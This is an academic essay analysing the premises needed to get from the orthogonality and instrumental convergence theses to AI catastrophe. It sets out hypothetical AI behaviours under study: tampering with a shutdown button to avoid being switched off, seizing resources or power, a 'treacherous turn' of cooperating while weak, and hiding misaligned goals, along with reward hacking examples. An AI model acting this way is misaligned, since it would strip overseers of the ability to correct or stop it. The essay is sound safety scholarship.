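# The missing premises between orthogonality, instrumental convergence and AI catastrophe

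## The two theses and why they do not by themselves imply disaster

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the arguments, Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) describe a small group who expect extinction by default, others who think catastrophe is unlikely but worth studying, and others who doubt that the risk deserves even that much attention. One much-discussed argument is that an AI system that pursues goals might gather power, because power helps with nearly any goal. People might then lose the ability to decide their own future, whether or not they survive, which is called disempowerment.

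The orthogonality thesis is that high intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that survival, resources and a few similar things are useful for almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out both under these names in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), building in part on Stephen Omohundro's 2008 papers about the "basic drives" of advanced AI. The two theses do not by themselves prove that advanced AI would be disastrous by default, though people often present them as proof. That conclusion also requires premises about what AI systems will in fact pursue, how much power they would seek, and whether anyone could stop them or offer them something better.

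### Final goals, instrumental goals and the theses themselves

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) roughly defines an agent as a system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and that behaves in whatever way it believes will best achieve those goals. The definition does not require consciousness or feelings.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal, or subgoal, is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only final goal is to calculate as many decimals of pi as possible. It needs electricity to calculate, so getting electricity is one of its instrumental goals.

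Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Bostrom hedges both the goals and the levels of intelligence with "more or less", which allows for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

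The orthogonality thesis is about planning skill, so it doesn't depend on what rationality or morality requires. Bostrom uses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be a superb planner, which is all the thesis needs. Similarly, even if moral facts exist and would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, a brilliant planner might lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

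The words "in principle" matter more than they look. The thesis concerns which combinations are possible, and Joe Carlsmith makes the same observation in a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a long report on the whole argument. It gives no odds on which combination a developer will end up with. Bostrom in fact lists "design competence" as one way to predict what a superintelligence will do: if its designers can reliably give it the goal they intend, expect it to pursue that goal. (He adds that doing so may not be easy.)

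The instrumental convergence thesis concerns means. Bostrom calls some things convergent instrumental values because an agent that has them is more likely to achieve its goal, and because this holds across "a wide range of final goals" and in many different situations. He infers that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He discusses five:

- Self-preservation. An agent that still exists next year can go on working towards a goal that extends into next year. For software the point is looser, since a program that can copy itself needn't protect any particular copy.
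- Goal-content integrity, which is Bostrom's name for keeping one's final goals unchanged. If someone rewrites the pi calculator to count grains of sand, the world gets fewer decimals of pi, so the calculator has a reason to prevent the rewrite.
- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning makes for better decisions, though an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need of it.
- Better technology, meaning more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values, as long as the gain exceeds the cost of developing it.
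- Resource acquisition. With mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any purpose. Even an agent that wanted to make exactly 32 paperclips could use spare resources to check its count, then check again, so long as it had nothing better to do with them.

Later writers, including Tarsney, often group all five as power-seeking, since each leaves an agent better able to achieve its goals. The thesis does not require an inner urge, so Bostrom avoids the word "drive". He compares convergent subgoals to filing a tax return, which most people do, though they have no craving to, because not filing would get in the way of everything else.

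### What Bostrom concluded, in 2012 and in 2014

Bostrom's conclusions in the 2012 paper are guarded. He argues from orthogonality that we "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human minds in many general fields) will share human values such as benevolence or humility. He argues from instrumental convergence that we also cannot assume that a superintelligence whose goal is to calculate pi would not interfere with human interests, because in many situations it would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, to eliminate threats to itself. A footnote adds: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

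He also grants that designers might arrange things so that the calculator does best by promoting human welfare. But he worries that if it came to expect more decimals from destroying humanity than from cooperating, its behaviour would change at once. These claims are all conditional, and they warn against assuming safety without predicting disaster.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) makes a bolder claim. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, quotes him calling existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion, a rapid process in which AI systems improve themselves. The book moves the remark about threats and resources from the footnote into the main text. But it also adds premises, and its argument goes roughly as follows.

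Being first could give a superintelligence a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other means large enough for complete world domination. It could then form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a power with no serious rival. Given orthogonality, its final goals could easily be quite unlike any human's. Given instrumental convergence, it would probably have reason to acquire resources without limit. Human bodies are made of useful matter, and people need many other resources to survive. So the first superintelligence could have both the power and a reason to do things that would kill everyone.

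Two of these steps, the first mover's advantage and the usefulness of human matter, appear in neither thesis. Another reconstruction, an argument map titled *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, also needs a premise beyond the two theses. This premise, called "Superpower", is that an early superintelligence has the mental and physical means to bring everything on Earth under its control. The map also strengthens the convergence thesis to say that *all* superintelligent systems, whatever their final goals, are likely to want as many physical resources as possible. In 2012 Bostrom claimed this only of many agents across a wide range of goals.

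The fact that an AI could easily have alien goals doesn't show that it will. Agar complains that Bostrom runs together two claims. The first is that progress in AI will probably produce a superintelligence that forms the goal of wiping out humanity, and that we could then do little about it. The second is that *if* a superintelligence forms such a goal, we could do little about it. Agar thinks the book's thought experiments support only the second. In Bostrom's story, extinction would more likely be a side effect than an aim, but the complaint still applies if the claims are reworded to reflect that.

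### Three ways for both theses to be true without disaster

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. So one possible situation in which both theses hold and no disaster follows is enough to show that the theses do not by themselves imply disaster. Suppose the pi calculator is a brilliant planner that cares only about decimals of pi and recognises that more computers would give it more of them.

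Suppose an AI runs in one company's data centre, with no money, robots or accomplices. It works out that a thousand data centres would be better than one, but also that an attempt to seize them would fail and the engineers would then delete it. So it keeps calculating where it is. Bostrom allowed for something close to this in 2012, when he wrote that agents without an easy way to acquire resources may often find the effort not worthwhile.

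Now suppose the AI is strong enough to have a fair chance of winning a fight, but people run the power stations and chip factories it depends on, and it can earn a share of their output by selling its services. Suppose also that trade would bring it 100 units of computing power, while force would bring 150 units if it worked and nothing if it failed, with even odds. Force is then worth 75 units on average, so an agent that chooses the higher average will trade. The convergence thesis still holds for this AI, because it seeks resources, but it gets them by buying them. Bostrom points out that an agent may miss good deals if nobody trusts it, and that it might therefore adopt keeping its word as a final goal and let others verify that it has done so.

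Or suppose the calculator could defeat people if they had no allies. Other AI systems of similar strength want computers for their own goals, and they join human governments in enforcing a rule that anyone who seizes computers by force loses the ones they already have. The calculator doesn't care about the people or machines the rule protects, but it follows the rule because breaking it would leave it with fewer decimals. In 2012 Bostrom thought that strategic considerations among several powerful agents might significantly qualify his examples, in ways that nobody yet fully understood.

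Neither orthogonality nor instrumental convergence implies that these situations are unstable. A defender of the argument will say that they are, because the weak AI may grow strong, people may run out of things worth buying, and the rival systems may form an alliance against everyone else. Those predictions may be right, but each is a substantial claim about the future that needs its own argument.

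The defender can also fairly say that nobody promised a deductive proof, and Bales and colleagues advise readers to take the arguments as aiming at plausibility. Read that way, the theses undermine the idea that a sufficiently intelligent system would be kind, or want little, simply because it was intelligent. Anyone who relied on that idea should now be more worried. How much more depends on how likely it is that the AI will be weak, well paid or constrained, and the theses don't help estimate that because they are true in all three cases.

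All three cases also give the calculator a goal without any regard for people and an appetite without limit. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds a gap before that point. He separates three claims that are easy to slide between:

- Goal Realization: some things would help with a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
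- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue them to such a degree that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Agents have several goals at once, and what helps with one may interfere with another. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly finds that an argument from convergence needs "substantial additional assumptions" to support the catastrophic version of the worry that AI systems will resist being switched off.

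The bank example is less reassuring than it may sound, because Thorstad has scruples and orthogonality means that an AI needn't have any. The example does show that the disagreement is over which goals real AI systems will have and how strongly those goals will outweigh everything else.

### The argument with its missing premises

The full argument relies on both theses and on their shared assumption that people will build and deploy highly capable AI agents that have goals. It also needs seven more premises.

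1. The goal premise: the AI systems that people actually build are likely to have final goals that people would reject.
2. The scale premise: such systems would seek power to a degree that endangers humanity as a whole.
3. The conflict premise: people stand in the way of these systems or hold what they need.
4. The capability premise: an AI, or a group of AIs, could overcome human opposition.
5. The no-better-deal premise: no cooperative arrangement serves the AI as well as taking power.
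6. The checks premise: no law, institution, overseer or rival stops the AI in time.
7. The outcome premise: the result for people is permanent and catastrophic.

If all seven premises hold, AI systems take control of the world against people's will, and this takeover is an existential catastrophe. The capability premise is false for the calculator that is too weak, the no-better-deal premise is false for the one that trades, and the checks premise is false for the one that is constrained.

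Other authors divide the same argument into fewer premises. Tarsney thinks it needs "two further significant premises" besides convergence. The first is that developers will struggle to be confident, before deployment, that they have trained an undesirable tendency out of an AI. The second is that a superhuman AI that values power would endanger humanity. Carlsmith's version, as Thorstad presents it, has six premises, two of which (that building powerful agents will become feasible, and that there will be strong incentives to do it) state the background assumption. The finer division helps readers see when an author has supported one premise and relied on another without saying so.

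The seven premises are not independent, and a strong version of one can imply others. The capability premise does this most. If an AI has a decisive strategic advantage, the checks premise follows, because no government or rival is strong enough to stop it. The no-better-deal premise nearly follows too, since a system that can take everything at little risk has little reason to settle for a share, though it might care somewhat about people or about keeping promises. This is why the 2014 argument needs so few steps. It also explains why the AI cooperates while weak and strikes once it is strong in the "treacherous turn", Bostrom's reply to the objection that developers would test an AI first. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, describes this scenario.

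Without a decisive advantage for the AI, the argument depends more on its other premises. Carlsmith's later essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* starts from an AI for which attempting a takeover is rational and has a realistic chance of success. He groups the requirements into the AI's capacity for planning, the content of its goals, and its overall incentives. Laws and rivals can affect the AI's choice before anyone breaks a rule. An AI that expects enforcement will value a takeover less, so an effective check weakens the no-better-deal premise as well as the checks premise.

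The scale premise can supply most of the conflict premise, because an AI that wants unlimited resources will eventually want the ones people live on. The conflict premise doesn't supply the scale premise, since two parties can fight over a single data centre without endangering humanity. People could also make the capability premise unnecessary by handing over power voluntarily. Bales and colleagues give the example of militaries letting AI control their drones. The AI would then have no opposition to overcome, though the result would be disempowerment without a takeover in the strict sense.

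The outcome premise depends on what counts as catastrophic. Tarsney distinguishes three possibilities. Disempowerment might be a catastrophe in itself, the AI's final goals might be ruinous once achieved, or its best means of getting power might include killing or enslaving people. If disempowerment is itself the catastrophe, the premise adds almost nothing once a lasting takeover is assumed. Carlsmith still states it as a separate premise, and loosely describes an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to civilisation.

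That leaves the goal premise, which is the hardest to replace. Bales and colleagues mention that people might deliberately build an AI to seek power, in which case the argument could do without instrumental convergence. Otherwise the argument depends on the goals that training actually produces. Bales and colleagues also discuss AI researcher Ben Goertzel's point that human intentions, training materials and technical limits will constrain those goals. The resulting goals may not be typical of goals in general, so both theses could be true and still have no bearing on the systems people end up building.

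## From goals an AI could have to power it would actually seek

Orthogonality has a weak and a strong reading, and the weak one isn't enough to support the goal premise. The weak reading, which is Bostrom's own, is about which minds are possible. On the strong reading, which is about likelihood, a system's intelligence is no evidence of its goals, so we should expect those goals to look like a random pick from everything a mind could want.

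The strong reading would nearly establish the goal premise by itself. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's image of a map of all possible minds, on which humans fill one tiny circle in a corner. A mind chosen at random from that map would almost certainly fall outside the circle. But developers don't choose minds at random, so the rarity of humanlike minds on the map doesn't show that the AI they build is unlikely to be humanlike. Similarly, almost every possible string of a million letters is gibberish, yet a library book usually makes sense because somebody wrote it.

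Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's goals are drawn at random, though he thinks it fair to object that training an AI for a task makes a desire to do that task more likely than the countless alternatives. Tarsney uses random goals only to represent ignorance, and says he has given no reason to think real goals will be close to random. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this way of arguing "designer neutrality". He thinks the most we can learn from a proof that assumes nothing about the designers is that they should use some judgment.

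A defender can answer that nobody knows how to set an AI's goals precisely, so a random draw from a wide range of goals is a fair way to model our ignorance. But we may still know roughly what those goals will be, just as someone who can't predict exactly where an archer's arrow will land may still be confident that it will land in the same field as the target.

Bostrom warns that it may be hard to give an AI the goal its developer intends, but a developer who wanted a sand-counter might also fail. However, he also claims that simple goals like counting sand would be easier to build into an AI than human-like values. That seems right if a programmer has to write the goal out, but it is less obvious for a system that learns from an enormous body of human writing. In any case, it is a separate claim from orthogonality.

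### Would a system clever enough to win rethink its goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the argument for catastrophe is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct it with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is orthogonality. They think both are true if read charitably, but the first is about general intelligence (the human kind, only more of it), while the second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal.

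So we should try to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, orthogonality looks doubtful to them, because humans reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could decide that there are better things to do, and a superintelligence could presumably do the same.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, loss of control looks doubtful. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human and threatens nobody, because it has no knowledge of anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, a game-playing program would have to reason about the world outside the game and work out that it runs on electricity and that people can cut the supply. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may decide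 to lose a battle to win the war. They think a dangerous AI would need to be more like the general. But if it can redefine its problems that freely, it is unclear why it would never ask whether its goal is worth pursuing.

They illustrate this with an imaginary "AlphaGo+++", a Go player with superhuman instrumental intelligence. The standard argument assumes that it can think thoughts like "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go", a distinction they find arbitrary.

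I think the line is less arbitrary than it looks, because their list of forbidden thoughts mixes facts with rankings. It is a fact that world domination would make people suffer, and a superintelligence would presumably know it. The claim that some things matter more than Go is a ranking, and an agent needs some standard to rank things by. If winning at Go is AlphaGo+++'s only standard, it will conclude that it should keep trying to win, however long it reflects. Orthogonality is compatible with an AI reflecting on its goals, as long as reflection need not lead every intelligent agent to the same ones.

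Müller and Cannon anticipate something like this, and suggest that perhaps an AI could see what is right and not be moved by it. But philosophers in several traditions, including Kant's, hold that really knowing what is right brings some motivation to do it, so anyone who wants to separate the two needs an argument. Bostrom had already described both the planner that can't grasp moral facts and an agent whose other desires are strong enough to override its desire to do what is right.

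These are again possibilities, so neither side has shown what a clever AI would probably do. Humans revise their goals partly because they start with many that conflict, and an AI whose training left it with a similar mixture might do the same. A pure Go maximiser would have no conflicting goals to prompt a revision, so the goals that training produces matter a great deal. Müller and Cannon also concede that a merely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

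### How training could produce the wrong goals

The better case for the goal premise rests on how developers train AI. They typically score a system's behaviour and adjust the system to score higher. Thorstad reviews two ways this can go wrong.

The first is reward misspecification, in which the reward doesn't quite match what the developers care about. Developers rewarded one simulated agent for having few visibly dry tomatoes, so it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering them. Another was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the top of the red brick when it let go. It learned to stand the red brick on end and let it fall. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines the same problem on a large scale, with a superintelligence whose goal is to cure cancer as fast as possible. It gives tumours to every living person because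 that is the quickest way to run the trials.

The second is goal misgeneralisation. Even when the scoring is correct, the system can learn a different goal that earned the same score during training. An agent trained to open chests with keys also came to value the keys, and when researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another learned to chop trees as fast as possible where they were abundant, and stripped the forest when it kept doing this where they were scarcer.

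Developers might not notice such mistakes, since they still struggle to understand how these systems work internally. And a capable AI with bad goals would have a reason to hide them.

Thorstad accepts that all of this can happen to some degree. But a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would also be misaligned, and no one would worry about it. The AI researcher Katja Grace likewise argued in 2022 that small differences in values need not be disastrous. Humans differ in their values too, and I would not consider it a catastrophe if my neighbour's preferences won out over mine.

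Whether a small error in an AI's values stays small depends on how those values add up. Suppose that an AI has ordinary human values but is slightly too fond of green tea. If the fondness levels off, its ideal world is much like ours with more tea. If every cup counts as much as the one before, without limit, then enough cups will outweigh everything else, including human survival. So Grace's objection works against the claim that any error is fatal, but it doesn't help much if the error is that the value of some good has no upper limit.

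Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough for the argument:

- Catastrophic underweighting: the AI cares far less than it should about some kinds of human disempowerment. Suppose it should count disempowerment as a loss of a million points, and it counts it as a loss of ten. Then it would accept our disempowerment for a modest gain.
- Rapid swamping: the AI values some other goal so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs our disempowerment. Suppose it does count disempowerment as a loss of a million points, but it also gains a point for every billion decimals of pi. If it could calculate two million billion decimals, it would come out ahead.

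He doesn't think the examples show that training will produce either. In his view, they come mostly from very simple systems, and none is nearly severe enough. A language model, by contrast, can work out what a badly worded instruction was supposed to mean. He tested Russell's scenario by asking GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, what it would do as a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It produced a list of sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused and gave moral reasons.

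That is thin evidence, though he offers it only as an illustration. The replies suggest that GPT-4o can represent what the instruction left out. But a good answer to a question about mass murder is easy to produce, and it doesn't show how a system would behave if it had tools, a long task and a score to raise. GPT-4o is also more than two years old, so its replies are a poor guide to newer systems, which could behave better or worse.

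Thorstad also argues more broadly that training on a wider range of situations leaves less room for goals to go astray, much as it does in people. I find this fairly persuasive for situations that resemble the training. But no developer can train an AI on the situation in which it could overpower humanity, which is where a hidden difference in goals would matter most. This limit on training supports Tarsney's premise about confidence before deployment, although he thinks it is unclear whether alignment will be difficult. So the goal premise has real support as a warning that some AI systems will have goals their developers didn't intend, but the evidence that those goals will be catastrophically bad is much weaker.

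### From a useful subgoal to a catastrophic one

Thorstad's three steps, given in the introduction, were that some things are useful for many goals, that many agents will pursue them, and that they will do so to a catastrophic degree. His bank example blocks the second step because scruples can stop an agent from pursuing something useful. Even if an AI has bad goals, the third step, the scale premise, needs its own argument.

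Gallow shows that even an agent without scruples may not seek power that would help it. Being a billionaire would help him with his goals, but he isn't going to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take, and he would probably fail. To predict whether an agent will pursue something, we need to know what the agent would have to give up for it as well as how much the agent values it.

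Some people reply that a superintelligence would be able to acquire money and technology at little cost. Gallow answers that this assumes something about the agent's desires, because a cost is something the agent doesn't want. An AI that only wanted to calculate pi might not want to spend even a second on conquest. The logic seems right, but I don't think it's very reassuring, because an AI that can run many copies of itself doesn't have to stop calculating in order to do something else.

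The third step is the hardest. Most of us want some money, few of us would rob a bank to get it, and very few of us want to rule the world. Thorstad points out that most people find the prospect of world domination unappealing, so expecting to fail isn't their only reason for not wanting it.

### Turner's theorem

Can mathematics do better than intuition here? The best-known attempt is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Thorstad gives a simplified version of it. An agent moves between a finite number of states, and each state has a reward that the agent collects whenever it is there. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. The power of a state s is

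Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect starting from s. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward of s itself, because power concerns the future. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. So power in this sense is roughly how well we would expect an agent to be able to do from a given position if we didn't know what it wanted.

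In the example, the agent starts at a junction, where it can shut down permanently, enter the left room or enter the right room. It can't leave a room once it's inside. Each room has two places that the agent can move between. In the right room it can also stay in either place indefinitely, but in the left room it can stay in only one of them.

I counted the outcomes in a small case to show how the argument works. The agent cares only about its long-run average reward, and the rewards 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are assigned, in any order, to shutdown and the four places in the rooms. Of the 120 possible orders, going right is the single best choice in 56, going left in 30, and shutting down in 28. The other six are ties. The agent can do better than shutdown in 90 of the 120 orders because there are more places other than shutdown where the high rewards could fall.

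Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose one state's possible futures include a copy of another's, possibly after relabelling the states. Then whatever we believe about the rewards, and however patient the agent is, the first state has at least as much power as the second under most ways of shuffling the rewards. They also show that moving towards more options tends to be optimal. Shutdown is a state with no options, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions. They infer that real agents of this type would generally stop us from deactivating them if they could, and they conjecture that very patient ones would accumulate resources to the detriment of everyone else.

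Thorstad has three objections. The first, which he calls premise shifting, is that the argument needs a reason to expect AI systems to try to disempower humanity, and the theorem doesn't give one. A tendency to resist shutdown explains why it would be hard to stop a system that was already trying, which is a later step in the argument. The conjecture about resources would be relevant, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. Power here means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, and even an agent with a harmless goal, such as saving the whales, would want that.

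I agree with him that the theorem doesn't establish the scale premise. But if it applied to real systems, it would still matter for the argument, because an AI that won't let anyone correct it makes every other mistake more damaging.

The second objection is that there is an easy fix, which is to replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has 95 states and the rooms have four places between them, the highest reward will be in Dreamland in 95 out of every 99 cases. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents will go there and stay.

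Either we can solve the problem by telling AI systems about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would notice that the sheep are all much the same and treat Dreamland like shutdown. Thorstad prefers the second answer, which implies that counting states is not a good way to predict what an agent would do. A defender could reply that outcomes in the real world differ in ways an agent would care about, while those in Dreamland don't. I think this is the right reply, but it requires an assumption about which differences agents care about, and the theorem was supposed to work without one.

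I think Thorstad's third objection is the strongest. The theorem concerns what happens when we shuffle an agent's rewards, but a real agent acts on the rewards it has. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those numbers were swapped, he would rob her. If blackmail and murder were also options, most ways of shuffling the numbers would make him a criminal. But he isn't law-abiding by luck, because his upbringing didn't set his values at random. Similarly, an AI that accepts shutdown might do so because of how its developers trained it.

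Turner's model doesn't include training, so it can't show how easily an AI could have ended up with different values. Thorstad is confident that even an imperfect moral learner with imperfect data would conclude that it should let itself be shut down rather than disempower humanity. That may be true, but it leaves open whether the AI would care about that conclusion, which was the question in the goal premise.

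### What follows if we know nothing about an AI's goals

Gallow asks what we can predict about the choices of a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He assumes that how much she wants each possible outcome is drawn independently, with no bias towards any outcome. If Sia faces a single choice between two options with different consequences, she is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more options, some biases appear.

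The first is towards options that leave less to chance. The value of an option to Sia is the average of her desires for its possible results, weighted by their probabilities, and averages vary less than single draws. Suppose that one option is sure to lead to a single result and another spreads its probability evenly over four. If the desires follow a bell curve, the value of the first option has twice the standard deviation of the second. The first option is therefore more often the best one available, and also more often the worst.

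The second bias is towards keeping her desires as they are, which is one of the five subgoals on Bostrom's list. The third is towards choices that lead to more choices. Suppose there are ten prizes, one a day, and Sia can take today's prize or wait for the next. The first prize will be her favourite one time in ten, so she waits nine times in ten.

Gallow doesn't find a general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. The third bias can even work against survival. If Sia must choose between safety, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette, which leads to the same choice again if she lives, then all else equal, a Sia who can commit to a plan will usually play, because more of her possible plans begin with playing.

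An option may be more likely than another and still be quite unlikely. People who pick a number up to a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone picks either.

One commenter on Gallow's draft objected that he had compared the wrong things. In a million-step task, Sia might be able to improve her technology at the start and have a larger effect with every later step. Even if she were equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans, almost all of the *best* plans could still begin with better technology. Gallow replied that there are more such plans but that they may also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which effect would be larger. The commenter answered that one could set up the example without either effect. I think the commenter has the stronger argument, because the convergence thesis is about first moves, and a result about pairs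 of complete plans does little to undermine it.

Tarsney's analysis gives more support to instrumental convergence. He treats an agent's position as the set of "lotteries" open to it, meaning the probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. More power means a larger set. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose position A over position B if A includes every lottery in B and at least one more. If A extends B's set in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose A and will accept some risk to reach it.

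Survival roughly fits the first pattern, since a living agent can usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. Information fits too, because an agent can ignore it. So this is more than a tautology about power being useful.

Real choices involve trade-offs, so there may be no fact about which option gives an agent more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to a half and leaves the others at a sixth each. An agent that wants only to avoid one terrible outcome should choose A, which rules that outcome out. An agent that wants only one of the four should choose B, which gives it a one-half chance of getting that outcome instead of one-third. So we can't predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals.

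The exception is absolute power, or something close to it. An agent that could bring about any outcome it liked would face no trade-offs, so nearly every goal favours getting into that position, unless the agent expects to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get there. Tarsney concludes that convergence is a good guide to how AI systems would behave if they had a realistic chance of near-absolute power, and a much poorer guide for systems in a world of many powerful parties where seeking power is risky.

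The scale premise therefore depends partly on the capability premise. Tarsney notes that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about, but that figure comes from assuming random goals.

### How much would be enough?

Bostrom has a more direct argument that an AI would want unlimited resources. People usually stop acquiring things when the next one isn't worth the effort. For a superintelligence, better technology keeps reducing the effort needed to obtain each further unit of matter and energy. If that effort falls towards zero, even a tiny benefit is enough to justify acquiring more.

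An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips might never stop checking its count, because more sensors and computers might raise its confidence from 99.99% to 99.999%.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, thinks we shouldn't accept this kind of reasoning on intuition, and asks what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. If it means raising the probability of achieving the goal, we have to say compared with what. He argues that philosophers' usual baselines, such as doing nothing, give wrong answers even in ordinary cases like applying for a job, and that we should compare actions with one another instead. He thinks this undermines the claim that acquiring *extreme* amounts of resources promotes almost any goal.

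In the paperclip example, it matters what the action is compared with. Taking over a galaxy may be better than doing nothing, but it is less clear that it is better than counting the paperclips again. Sharadin also suspects that any such reasons to acquire resources are usually extremely weak.

I think the main problem with the example is how little the AI has left to gain. If it is 99.99% sure it has met its goal, at most one ten-thousandth of the goal's value remains, so almost any other concern, or a small risk of losing the paperclips, would be enough to stop it. It carries on only if it cares about nothing else and expansion has almost no downside. An AI with satiable goals could still seek power, though. An agent that is easy to please, in Tarsney's terms, wants protection against the few outcomes it would hate, and how it would treat us depends on whether it sees us as a threat.

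A short time horizon is a better protection against power-seeking. Gallow imagines that Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. She has no use for advanced technology or your atoms, because getting them would delay the milk. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes a goal that "extends some way into the future", and Sia's barely does.

Unfortunately, people will also want AI systems for longer jobs than fetching milk. Tarsney expects developers to build increasingly agentic systems, because an AI that carries out complex plans without supervision could have enormous economic value. An AI could manage a six-month project without caring what happened in the seventh month. But extra resources would still be useful to it during those six months, and developers would have to make sure that its concern ended when the project did.

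The last possibility is that the AI might refuse to seize power even when that was the best way to achieve its goals, as Thorstad refuses to rob banks. Tarsney points out that if agents can have aversions of any strength, no subgoal is certain to attract them. He adds that power may still be more likely to attract an agent than to repel it, because if we know nothing about the agent, an aversion to power is no more likely than a taste for it.

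But we aren't truly ignorant, because developers can try to train in an aversion to taking power over people, and nobody sensible is trying to train in a taste for it. A firm enough refusal to take such power would make the scale premise false, even for an AI with goals we would otherwise reject. A refusal that covered only obvious violence might not, since an AI could also gain power through a long series of purchases, favours and promotions, none of which looked like a seizure.

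## Which convergent subgoals conflict with human interests

An AI that gathered power through purchases and favours might never harm anyone. The argument for catastrophe therefore needs the conflict premise that people stand in the AI's way or hold what it needs. Whether they do depends on the subgoal and how far the AI has pursued it.

People can come into conflict with an AI because they threaten it. They can switch it off, change its goals or build a rival. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares emphasize the threat of a rival in an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A new superintelligence could destroy the existing AI or demand a share of the universe's resources. The existing AI can't control when people will build a rival, so it might have to act before it is ready.

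People can also own or use things that would help an AI, such as land, power stations and computer chips, or they can simply be bystanders. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence would harm us out of indifference rather than malice, much as a company harms frogs when it drains a marsh to build houses.

What the AI would have to do depends on whether people threaten it, own something it needs, or are bystanders. People who can no longer interfere are no longer a threat, even if they are alive and well. An AI that needs a power station might buy the electricity instead of seizing the station. Bystanders are in some ways the worst placed, because the AI gains nothing by sparing them and so may not take even an easy precaution. Strictly speaking, the conflict premise doesn't cover them, since they neither block the AI nor hold anything it wants. But a large enough side effect, such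 as the heat from a vast amount of machinery, could harm them as much as a war would.

### Staying switched on

Resisting shutdown conflicts with human interests even at small scale, because a single AI that resists an engineer's attempt to switch it off threatens human control.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a theorem, explained in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, about an agent with a shutdown button that someone may press. The agent can leave the button alone or tamper with it, either by making a press less likely or by pressing it itself. Thornley assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and cares only about the results of tampering, not the tampering itself. It follows that the agent will tamper with the button unless it doesn't care whether it is shut down.

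Suppose an AI expects to achieve 80 units of its goal if it keeps running and 20 if it shuts down, and there is an even chance that someone will press its shutdown button. If it leaves the button alone, it expects 50 units. If it reduces the chance of a press to one in ten, it expects 74, so it does that. If it instead expected 20 units from running and 80 from shutting down, it would press the button itself.

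Thorstad objects that nobody in this model asks the AI to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when he tells it to. A request to shut down is evidence that something has gone wrong. If the request makes the AI expect only 10 units from carrying on, it will prefer the 20 it gets from shutting down. An AI that cares about people's wishes has another reason to comply.

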